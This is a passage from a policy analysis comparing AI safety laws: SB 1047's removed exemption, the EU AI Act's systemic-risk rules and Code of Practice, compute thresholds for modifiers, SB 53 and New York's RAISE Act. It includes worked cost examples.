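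Cheaper computing would have made the mistake worse. At $1 per 10^18 FLOP, a fine-tuned copy qualified as a derivative under that clause if the fine-tuning used between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the price fell to a third of that, 3 × 10^25 FLOP would cost $10 million. No amount of fine-tuning could then satisfy both conditions, so the clause would have applied to no models unless the agency raised the compute limit.

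## Why the exemption was removed, and the case for keeping it

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) explained its decision to cut the exemption in less than a page of a 36-page analysis. It objected that developers had to judge a model before it existed. It also thought it made little sense to exempt some models from a bill whose premise was that models above a certain amount of compute are inherently risky. Neither reason is well supported by the bill's wording, though the committee could have made a better case for removal.

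### The history of the catch-22

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) first described the "perpetual catch-22" in a letter of 26 March, on behalf of a coalition of trade associations. The bill still required developers at that time to decide before training whether they could make a positive safety determination. CalChamber concluded that the bill "illogically prevents them from training frontier models altogether".

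This was wrong even in March. A developer had to make a determination, but it could be negative. The bill's next version, the California Legislature's text of 8 April, lists what a developer without a positive determination had to do before training and "until" it had one. That list would have been pointless if such a developer could not train.

Wiener made the determination optional in April. The coalition's letter of 8 May, published as SIIA's *SB 1047 Sen. Approps. Coalition Oppose* (2024), acknowledged that the determination had become "permissive" but called this "a distinction without a difference", because a developer without an exemption still had to meet the same requirements as before. That is a fair complaint about the cost of compliance, but it also shows that developers could avoid the catch-22 by training under the full duties. The May letter doesn't mention the catch-22. The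 coalition raised it again in June, in the passage the committee quoted, reworded to fit the new standard of "reasonable assurance".

CalChamber's argument had some truth, but it applied to a different clause. Under the 5 June text, a developer without an exemption had to refrain from training if there remained an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, could use a hazardous capability to cause one of the listed harms. This required a judgment about a model that did not yet exist, but a much easier one than the exemption required, because the developer could take its safeguards into account and had to stop only if the remaining risk was unreasonable. The committee's amendments replaced this ban, the only clause that could have stopped a developer from training, with a duty to take "other reasonable measures". The committee also used CalChamber's argument to delete the exemption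 clause, although that clause could not have prevented training.

The catch-22 never applied to the testing route, so the committee could have deleted only the comparison route. Its analysis does not discuss this option.

### Compute as a verdict or as a filter

The committee's other reason, that the exemption contradicts the bill, holds only if training a model with 10^26 FLOP makes it dangerous. But the exemption treated compute as a reason to look more closely at a model. Exempting models that turn out not to be dangerous is consistent with that, just as a hospital can call patients back after a doubtful scan and then send most of them home.

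The committee did not really believe that compute was enough either, since it had conceded a page earlier that models of this size might turn out to be harmless. Its remedy was to let the Frontier Model Division change the compute thresholds by regulation from 2027, partly to keep the Division from being overwhelmed. But a compute threshold can't separate dangerous models from harmless ones trained with the same amount of compute. Suppose three companies each train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP: a general model that can help with serious cyberattacks, a much weaker general model, and a weather model. A threshold of 10^26 covers all three, and a threshold of 5 × 10^26 covers none. Under the exemption, the second and third companies could have dropped most of their duties while the first kept them.

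A stronger version of the committee's point is that legislators chose a compute threshold because they did not trust anyone's forecast of what a very large model could do, and the comparison route let a developer escape the threshold by making such a forecast. This is a good argument against letting a company claim the exemption when its model is close to the comparison model, but a poor one against an exemption based on tests of the finished model.

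### The duties that replaced it

Under the committee's amendments, every developer of a covered model had to set up a governance programme and assess its model's risks. Wiener revised these duties in August. The table shows what they would have meant for Zenith, the company from the earlier example whose model is weaker than an already exempt one.

| Duty | Zenith under the 5 June text, exempt by comparison | Zenith under the final text |
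|---|---|---|
| Security | None | Protections "appropriate in light of the risks" |
| Shutdown capability | None | Required before training |
| Safety protocol | None | Required before training, with a redacted copy for the public |
| Risk assessment | None beyond the comparison | Required before release, with test records that Zenith keeps for as long as the model is available and five more years |
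| Outside audit | None | Every year from 2026 |
| Statement to the state | One certificate giving the basis for the exemption | One within 30 days of release or other first use, then one a year |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, for a shorter list of incidents | Within 72 hours, for the full list |

The August amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. The new standard judges a developer by whether it acted as a reasonable person would have in its position, rather than by what it can show about its model. Calvin explained the change by noting that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody can foresee every harm. He also noted that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing liability law. A developer that tests carefully but reaches the wrong conclusion has a better defence under this standard.

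The final text left Zenith some room to argue that its model was too weak to be dangerous. Before release, it had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling one of the listed harms, by then called critical harms. If not, few safeguards would have been "appropriate". A court deciding whether Zenith had taken reasonable care could have compared its protocol with those of developers of "comparably powerful" models, not necessarily with those of the leading companies. Zenith could also count its safeguards when it judged the risk, which the exemption had never allowed. Greenblatt thought developers could still proceed sensibly by making this kind of safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough), although it would be more burdensome than an exemption.

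A good argument of this sort could lighten some of the duties but could not remove any. Zenith still needed a shutdown capability, a protocol and a yearly audit, even if everyone agreed that its model was harmless.

The final text also excluded harms from publicly available information only if an ordinary person could find that information from a source *other than a covered model*. A developer could therefore no longer excuse its model's help with a weapon by pointing to another covered model that gave the same help. The June baseline had allowed this when the other model was exempt.

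One of the August changes addressed a problem similar to the one CalChamber had described. Until then, developers had to name their specific tests before training. Calvin wrote that this might not be possible because testing can be iterative. The new version instead required developers to record the tests before release. Legislators could have made that change without changing the exemption.

### Whether removal made anyone safer

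Greenblatt thought that removing the exemption would make compliance notably more expensive and, as far as he could tell, would not improve safety. The leading companies would have lost least, because they would have had to train under the full duties anyway. Companies behind the frontier lost the chance to claim an exemption before they started training. The change made Greenblatt less certain that the bill was good, though he still thought it would probably do more good than harm. Mowshowitz, who also supported the bill, thought the exemption had done "an excellent job" of protecting harmless models and accused critics of wilfully misrepresenting it.

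The committee accepted the argument made by CalChamber, which opposed the bill, but the companies CalChamber represented ended up with more duties as a result.

Removing the exemption also strengthened an objection from the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that also opposed the bill. The group argued that the bill favoured the largest existing models and products built on them, so other companies would produce fewer new models. With the exemption, a company that was behind could train its own large model with little paperwork. Without it, the company could avoid the full duties only by staying below the thresholds or by fine-tuning someone else's model within the set limits. This gave it another reason to build on a competitor's model.

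The committee responded to complaints about cost by saying the duties were "not onerous". They applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and they resembled what the large developers already claimed to do. This response is reasonable for a company that has publicly promised to test for weapons knowledge, but less convincing for one that trains a large weather model and has never had a reason to run such tests.

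Greenblatt's claim about safety is harder to assess, because it depends on how often developers would have claimed the exemption wrongly. An exemption does more good than harm if

cost saved > P(hazardous) × P(duties would have prevented a disaster) × size of the disaster

where P(hazardous) is the chance that the exempt model is hazardous after all, and the second probability assumes that it is. Suppose the duties cost $5 million per model, one exempt model in 50 is hazardous, and for such a model there is a 10 percent chance that the skipped duties would have prevented a disaster. With damage of $500 million, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.1 × $500 million, or $1 million, and the exemption is worth having. With damage of $50 billion, the expected loss is $100 million, and it clearly isn't. But if the chance that the model is hazardous is one in 100,000, as it might be for a weather model,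 even the larger disaster adds only $50,000.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has good ones, but they show where the disagreement lies. Greenblatt's argument is strong for companies that are far behind the frontier or working in a harmless field, and those were the companies he was most concerned about. It is much weaker for a company just behind the leader, where a small forecasting error could matter a lot.

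The better argument for removal concerns the developer's incentives. The committee described the exemption as a way for developers to "self-certify" that their models were harmless, and opened its analysis with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned that these companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". A developer that certifies its own exemption saves money whether or not its model qualifies. The threat of a lawsuit discourages false certification only if someone can find out about it, and under the comparison route there might have been no test results to find.

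A basic risk assessment for every large model would have produced a record. The final text required enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and gave auditors access to unredacted material. The developer would still have done the assessment itself and had an incentive to reach a convenient answer, but an auditor could have seen how it reached that answer. Greenblatt's remark does not account for this gain in safety, but the gain didn't require the full set of duties. Legislators could have kept the exemption and required every developer that claimed it to test its finished model, keep the results and show them to an auditor. Companies behind the frontier would then have paid for tests and an audit but avoided the other duties.

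### Newsom's objection about smaller models

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) said the central question was whether to regulate models by their cost and the number of computations used to build them, or by their actual risks. He thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" when a large system performed them.

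CalChamber's coalition had been making a similar case since March, arguing that the bill's definition of a covered model was both too broad and too narrow because smaller or weaker models could be riskier than large ones. In the same letters, it criticised the performance clause as unclear, although only that clause could cover models below the compute threshold. The bill Newsom received no longer had the clause, so it was more open to his objection than the version the Senate had passed.

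The performance clause would have addressed about half of the objection. It would have covered cheap general-purpose models that scored well enough on its general benchmarks, but it would have missed most specialised models, such as protein-design tools, however dangerous their one skill was.

The exemption could only remove duties, so it would not have helped with small models, but it would have better addressed Newsom's complaint about basic functions. The developer of a large model without hazardous capabilities could have been exempt from most of the duties, whatever customers used the model for. If the model did have such a capability, the developer would have owed all of them, even if customers only used it to summarise emails.

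Newsom wanted the law to consider how people use a system, including whether they deploy it in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz replied that this means letting companies develop systems unsafely and then telling people how they may use them, with no way to enforce those limits. His argument is stronger for the harms SB 1047 addressed, because someone who wants to build a biological weapon will not register that as a high-risk use.

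The exemption was nevertheless the part of the bill closest to what Newsom had asked for, because it depended on what a model could do and not only on its size. There is no sign that keeping it would have prevented the veto. His veto message does not mention the exemption, which would not have addressed his main complaint.

To answer that complaint, a law would have to cover small models in dangerous fields based on their abilities, and someone would first have to find and test those models. California's legislators did the opposite with SB 53, the frontier AI bill that followed in 2025. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one of the changes they made to address opposition was to exclude foundation models below the compute threshold.

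## Showing lower risk under European and other rules

The European Union lets the developer of a very large model avoid the heaviest duties by showing that the model is less capable than its size suggests. California dropped a similar procedure. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places light duties on developers of all "general-purpose" models, mainly documentation and a copyright policy. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

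The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, the EU's executive, interprets these categories. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. A model that meets both criteria but can do only a narrow set of tasks is not general-purpose.

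The Commission lists a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP as an example of a model that isn't general-purpose. Developers of large weather models, who had some of the best claims to an exemption in California, therefore don't need one in Europe. A protein-design tool would probably also fall outside the general-purpose category, even if it were dangerous.

### Arguing against the presumption of systemic risk

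Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can change this threshold, but it was still in the law as amended to 27 July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*). That month's amendments mostly concerned other parts of the Act (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026).

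10^25 FLOP costs $10 million at the earlier price of $1 per 10^18 FLOP. The Act therefore presumes that a model trained with $10 million of compute is among the most advanced in the world. This is often wrong, and will be wrong more often as the leading companies spend more.

The European Commission's *Article 52*, from the same online copy, contains the remedy. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, it may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The guidelines describe two ways to argue this:

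- The model lacks high-impact capabilities, so the presumption is wrong.
- The model has high-impact capabilities but still poses no systemic risk.

The developer has to supply the evidence, and for the first argument the Commission asks whether it is "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. Developers should include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, data and expected tools. The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so the case is easier to make for a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP than for one at 10^26.

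Safeguards don't help with the second argument, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. The same reasoning applied under SB 1047. In California, though, the developer would have decided for itself, while in Europe the Commission accepts or rejects the developer's arguments and gives reasons. Before rejecting them, it must send the developer a draft decision and allow a response.

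Presenting arguments does not suspend the developer's duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for systemic risk. If it accepts them, the duties end when the developer learns of the decision. A developer planning a long training run might notify the Commission early enough to get an answer before the run passes 10^25 FLOP, but Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision.

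An acceptance is also provisional. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if the information proves misleading or substantially incomplete. SB 1047 had no such rule for dangers discovered after release.

**Relative and absolute danger.** Under SB 1047, the test was whether a model could help cause specified harms, while the European test is mainly whether the model is among the most advanced. The Commission expects the level of the most advanced models to rise over time. Suppose that in 2026 Zenith trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP that is about as good as the best models of early 2025. Zenith could argue that its model is well behind the leaders and should not count as one with systemic risk, without having to show that the model is useless to a hacker.

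This makes the evidence much easier to gather, because a developer can compare benchmark scores without working out which score on a virology test corresponds to mass casualties. But if the leading models become dangerous and the rest follow a year later, developers could still have a good argument for releasing the dangerous models that are a year behind. As a partial remedy, the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative, whatever the model's training compute, if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A developer that wants the Commission to reconsider must wait six months and offer new reasons.

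Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* called the guidelines' procedure for contesting classification a key contribution, since the Commission's preliminary version had not covered it. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but Article 52 doesn't require it to publish developers' arguments or its replies. Outsiders will therefore have trouble learning what evidence is enough to persuade the Commission.

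Developers have had more reason to take the procedure seriously since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A developer that never notifies the Commission also risks a fine.

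### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Under the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a developer whose model has systemic risk can still get lighter treatment by showing that it is similarly safe to or safer than another model. Developers can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code calls the comparison model a "safe reference model" and the developer's model a "similarly safe or safer model". The developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model can qualify for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

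The rule resembles SB 1047's comparison route, but nearly every condition is different.

| | SB 1047's comparison route | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Which models can serve as the comparison | One outside the bill that manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities, or one that is already exempt | One on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or one that has been through a full risk assessment, with acceptable results and a report to the EU's AI Office |
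| Doubts about the comparison model | An exempt model's status might fail, with unclear results | No other reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable |
| Knowledge of the comparison model | No specific requirement | Enough visibility into its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards |
| Ways the new model could cause harm | No separate analysis | No materially different scenario that the developer can reasonably foresee |
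| Test scores | Senate text: lower on all the general benchmarks. 5 June text: no benchmark condition | Equal or lower on all relevant light benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error |
| Other differences | No greater general capability | No known difference likely to raise the risk materially, including in safeguards |
| Allowance for uncertainty | A reasonable margin for safety | A margin wide enough for measurement errors and missing information |
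| Timing | Before training, on a forecast | After running the benchmarks on the model |
| If the comparison model loses its status | Not addressed | Six months to find another or take on all the skipped duties |

The main gap in the California route was its handling of models that are weak in general but strong in one dangerous field. The Code deals with these better. Under the Code, a company that had trained a mediocre general model to excel at hacking would have to run benchmarks relevant to hacking and take into account that it had trained the model for that purpose.

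It also handles noise more practically than the Senate text. It still requires equal or lower scores on all relevant benchmarks, but it lets developers disregard minor capability increases that do not materially raise the risk. The light benchmarks are a compromise, since a quick set of questions may miss skills that a longer test would reveal.

The visibility condition strongly affects who benefits. Under the Code, a developer is presumed to know enough about its own models and about any model for which it has all the information needed for a full risk assessment, including the parameters. Zenith would rarely have that information for one of Acme's closed models. It could try to show in some other way that it knew enough, with a wider safety margin, or use an open-weight model whose developer had published plenty of detail. Otherwise, the rule mostly helps a company that releases a series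 of similar models and wants to compare each with the last. Greenblatt, by contrast, had expected the California exemption to help mainly the companies trailing the leader.

Long chains of comparisons, in which each model serves as the reference for the next, are less of a worry under the Code than in California. A model released since July 2025 can serve as a reference only after a full risk assessment. A model that got lighter treatment has skipped parts of that assessment, so it arguably cannot be a reference. The exception is models already on the market in July 2025, which need no assessment under the Code, though the developer must still know enough about them and have no reason to think their risks unacceptable.

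The reward is smaller too. For a similarly safe or safer model, a developer can skip:

- testing by independent outside evaluators before release;
- free access for outside evaluators after release;
- the update that it would otherwise send to the AI Office every six months for its most capable models;
- publication of a summary of its report on the model, and of its general safety framework if all its models qualify.

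A developer that qualifies still has to identify and analyse the risks, write the report, maintain safeguards and report serious incidents. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Siméon Campos called the notion of safer models "pretty broad ranging" and named it as one of the clauses that focus the Code on the frontier. That fairly describes which models could qualify, but a developer that qualifies gets much less relief than a California exemption would have given it.

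### The open-weight exception to the security rules

The Code also contains a far simpler comparison, which exempts a developer from its security commitment for any model whose capabilities are "inferior to" those of at least one model that anyone can download. This is the clearest case in European rules of a cheap open-weight model allowing another developer to qualify for an exemption.

The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free open-weight model. This holds even if the open-weight model is dangerous, so the Code does not require it to be safe. SB 1047's comparison route did, because it lifted duties meant to prevent misuse as well as theft.

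The exception covers more closed models as open-weight models improve. AISI's hacking tests suggest that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. If the general gap were about six months, a closed model that led the field at its release would need the Code's security measures for about that long, unless its developer kept improving it. The Code doesn't specify how to judge whether one model is inferior to another. If a closed model is worse at most things but better at biology, a developer that relied on an overall score would leave the one skill worth stealing unprotected. That developer would risk breaching the Act, whose own duty to provide adequate cybersecurity contains no such exception.

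### Companies that modify someone else's model

The Act calls the company responsible for a model its "provider". It doesn't specify when a company that modifies another's model becomes a provider too, so the Commission filled the gap in its guidelines. A modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, the Commission uses compute:

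compute used for the modification > 1/3 × compute used for the original model

SB 1047's limit was 25 percent in the 5 June text. The European limit applies only to companies other than the original provider. If the original provider keeps training its own model, the Commission treats the result as a later stage of the same model, with the same duties.

A modifier that doesn't know how much compute went into the original model, and can't estimate it, uses a substitute figure. For a base model with systemic risk, the substitute is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other base model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

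The table shows what it would cost a company called Acme to cross the threshold, at $1 per 10^18 FLOP. The first model has 4 billion parameters and the third has 400 billion, and their developers trained both on 15 trillion tokens.

| Base model | Compute of the base | Acme crosses the line at | Cost to Acme | Acme's duties after crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^23 | $120,000 | Limited to the modification |
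| Medium model | 3 × 10^24 | 10^24 | $1 million | Limited to the modification |
| Large model with systemic risk | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $12 million | All the duties for systemic risk |
| Unknown compute, no systemic risk | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | $33,000 | Limited to the modification |
| Unknown compute, systemic risk | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | $3.3 million | All the duties for systemic risk |

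A cheap base makes the line easy to cross. With $2 million of training, Acme would become the provider of a model built on either of the first two bases but not the third, even though its version of the third would probably be the most capable. The guidelines include examples of even smaller models, which range from 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters and from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Even at the top of that range, Acme would cross the line for about $220,000.

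The Commission anticipated this objection. It argued that a proportional line treats models of different sizes equally, because a given modification also takes less compute on a smaller model. The formula from the start of this report shows why. If Acme trains all the parameters of the base on new text, then

Acme's compute ÷ original compute ≈ (6 × parameters × new tokens) ÷ (6 × parameters × original tokens) = new tokens ÷ original tokens

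The number of parameters cancels out, so Acme crosses the threshold at 5 trillion new tokens for both the small and the large model in the table. That is far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses, and 25 million times the roughly 200,000 tokens that OpenAI's guidance suggested for a first noticeable change in behaviour.

The Commission's argument works when a base model is cheap because it is small, but less well when it is cheap because its developer used little data. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and Acme would cross the threshold by training it on another third of a trillion tokens, for $40,000. The argument is also weaker for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. Generating the attempts can take a lot of compute, so Acme could get closer to the threshold without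 collecting much new data.

### What a modifier owes

Crossing SB 1047's 25 percent line with a cheap base model had almost no effect. Crossing the EU's line does create duties, but for most cheap base models the Commission limits them to the modification. Acme has to add details of its changes and new training data to the existing documentation. Its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data it used. If Acme is based outside the EU, it also has to appoint a representative there. If it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and makes no money from it, it can skip the documentation and the representative, but it still needs the copyright policy and the summary.

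The rules are much stricter for Acme if the base model has systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that Acme's version has high-impact capabilities, and Acme must meet the full set of duties for the most advanced models. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risks. Acme must notify the Commission and can argue in the notification against the classification, for example if it has turned a general model into a narrow one that is worse at everything else.

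The guidelines' section on modifiers does not cover a base just below the threshold. Suppose Acme adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP to a base of 8 × 10^24. Acme has crossed the one-third line and the total is 1.1 × 10^25, but neither company reached 10^25 alone. SB 1047 left a similar question about whose compute counted. The AI Act more clearly suggests that the total counts, since the presumption depends on the "cumulative" compute used to train the model. Acme would be wise to assume that it does, in which case it would have full duties after spending $3 million.

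### Criticism of the one-third line

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission will judge what counts as a "significant change" case by case, so a company can't be certain that it is safe below the compute threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sounds firmer, saying that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. The guidelines call the same figure only "an indicative criterion", and a cautious company would follow them because they are more detailed.

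The difference matters most for cheap, harmful changes. Someone who spends a few thousand dollars removing a model's safeguards may significantly change its systemic risk while using a tiny fraction of the original compute. That person is not a provider on the firm reading, but the Commission could decide otherwise on the indicative one.

The substitute figures can sharply lower a modifier's limit when the original developer keeps its compute secret. If a base took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and Acme knows it, Acme can use up to 10^26 FLOP before it becomes a provider. If Acme doesn't know the figure and can't work it out, its limit falls to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a thirtieth as much. The problem may be worst with older bases, because companies that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, including its documentation rules.

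According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission's final guidelines kept the draft's one-third threshold but clarified that it applied only to other companies and that crossing it was an indication of a new provider. The Commission also wrote that few modifications would currently cross the threshold, that more might as companies spent more on modifying models, and that its approach could change.

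### The American export rule of January 2025

A short-lived US rule also compared closed models with open ones, but for a different purpose. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of the weights of some AI models. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, the new control on weights covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same compute threshold as in SB 1047.

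A closed model above that line was exempt from the control if it was less capable than the best open-weight model. The reasoning matches that of the Code's security exception. Requiring an export licence achieves nothing if a foreign buyer can download something better, so the exemption did not require the open-weight model to be harmless. Each stronger open-weight release would have exempted more closed models, without any action by their developers. The rule had a separate provision for fine-tuned models, since a company might otherwise have trained an open-weight model further in private and disputed whether the result was open or closed.

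The department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, before exporters had to comply with most of it. As with SB 1047, nobody found out how a developer would have proved that its model was weaker than another.

### A fast track for clearly harmless models

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, proposed a different kind of exemption in a model federal bill in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most advanced AI to get permits from a new federal agency. The bill's definitions could have covered systems that nobody considered a security threat, such as self-driving cars and recommendation engines, so it included a fast-track exemption with a short form in place of the full application.

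This would have suited the large weather model better than either of SB 1047's routes, because its developer could have explained what the model was for without having to find a comparison model or design tests for weapons knowledge. It would have helped Zenith little. A general-purpose chatbot two years behind the leaders may be just as harmless as a weather model, but its developer can't show that by describing its purpose.

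## Lighter duties for smaller companies in American laws and bills since 2025

California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI laws since Newsom vetoed SB 1047. All three give lighter duties to developers with no more than $500 million in annual revenue, whatever their models can do. A developer cannot reduce its duties under any of these laws by showing that its model is harmless.

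Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as using "the same core regulatory template". They cover only foundation models, meaning models that are trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many different tasks. This excludes a large weather model, as European law does, and probably a tool that only designs proteins. The compute threshold is 10^26 FLOP, as in SB 1047, but without that bill's $100 million minimum cost, so the threshold does not rise as computing gets cheaper.

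The laws concern "catastrophic risk", the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

### California's two tiers

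SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, a year after Newsom's veto, and took effect in January 2026. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" roughly as a company that trains a foundation model above the compute threshold. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

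| Subject | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Report published with each new model | Seven basic items, such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | None | Write one, publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Risks from using its models internally | None | Send the state a summary, normally every three months |
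| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The same |
| Public statements | Nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | The same, and nothing false about its framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation, and a notice of employees' rights | Also an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty | None in the Act | Up to $1 million per violation |

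Small developers also face weaker enforcement, as the last row shows. A small developer that never publishes its report breaks the law, but the Attorney General can seek the Act's civil penalty only from large developers. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue a developer of any size.

The legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". This phrase combines being small with being behind the frontier, though a company can easily be only one of these. SB 1047's comparison route was for companies behind the frontier, while SB 53's lower tier is for small ones.

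Suppose Zenith, with revenue of $100 million, trains a weak general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It has only the duties in the middle column. If a telephone company with revenue of $20 billion buys Zenith, the parent's revenue counts too, so Zenith has all the duties in the right-hand column from the next year, although its model has not changed. If another company with revenue of $100 million trained a model that was better at hacking than any other, it would have the same light duties as the independent Zenith and would not be required to test for hacking.

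Legislators acknowledged this gap in another finding, where they wrote that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

### Fine-tuning another company's frontier model

Under SB 53, whether someone who modifies a model becomes a frontier developer depends on two definitions in section 22757.11 that are hard to reconcile. The law has no equivalent of SB 1047's 25 percent threshold or Europe's one-third threshold.

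Subdivision (h) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold in subdivision (i), which is 10^26 FLOP. Under subdivision (i), the total "shall include computing for the original training run" and for any later fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

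Suppose Acme downloads an open-weight model that another company trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and fine-tunes it with 10^24 FLOP for about $1 million.

On the first reading, only Acme's own compute counts. Subdivision (h) refers to what "the person has used", and Acme has used 1 percent of the threshold, so it is not a frontier developer. The sentence about later modifications still has a purpose, because it stops a developer from splitting up its own training to stay under the threshold. A company that used 8 × 10^25 FLOP for the original run and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning could not claim to be below it.

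On the second reading, the two companies' compute counts together. Subdivision (h) uses the measure in subdivision (i), which includes the original run and does not require the "preceding" model to be the developer's own. Acme's model then has a total of 1.21 × 10^26 FLOP, which makes Acme a frontier developer. A compliance guide, JD Supra's *California SB 53*, describes the measure as "cumulative compute across initial training and subsequent fine-tuning". That fits the second reading, but it would also be true if one company had done all the training.

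The first reading is stronger. Subdivision (h) already requires the person to have trained a frontier model, so the further condition on the compute that person used would add almost nothing if someone else's compute could satisfy it. The second reading would also count anyone who spent $100 fine-tuning a large enough open-weight model as a frontier developer, which is hard to reconcile with the legislature's wish to spare smaller companies.

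But the first reading leaves a gap like the one in SB 1047. If one company trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another trains it further with the same amount, the result is a frontier model, but neither company is a frontier developer.

The choice between the readings has limited consequences for a small company, because the lower tier requires so little. It matters much more to a large company outside the AI industry, because the $500 million test counts all revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. On the second reading, a supermarket chain that fine-tuned Acme's base model for customer service would be a large frontier developer. It would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and could face fines of $1 million.

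A cheap base model barely changes the result. If the base model was trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, Acme would have to add more than 10^26 FLOP on the first reading, and more than 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP on the second, at a cost of $64 million.

### New York's lost rule on distillation

An earlier New York State Senate print of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. It also covered any model, however cheap, made by applying "knowledge distillation" to such a model. Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one, or on its answers, so that the smaller one gains similar capabilities.

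Under that rule, a model that Acme trained for $1 million on a covered model's answers would have been a frontier model. Acme would still have had few duties, because nearly all of them fell on large developers. A large developer was a company that had trained at least one frontier model costing more than $5 million and had spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. The distillation rule would mainly have stopped the largest companies from treating their own cheaper models as unregulated.

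Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected in her memorandum that the bill would put broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

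The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the earlier article and replaces it with definitions taken almost word for word from California. It has no rule on distillation. Training a new model on an older model's answers doesn't modify the older model, so the compute used to train the older one presumably doesn't count toward the threshold. A distilled model can therefore come close to a frontier model in ability and remain far below the threshold.

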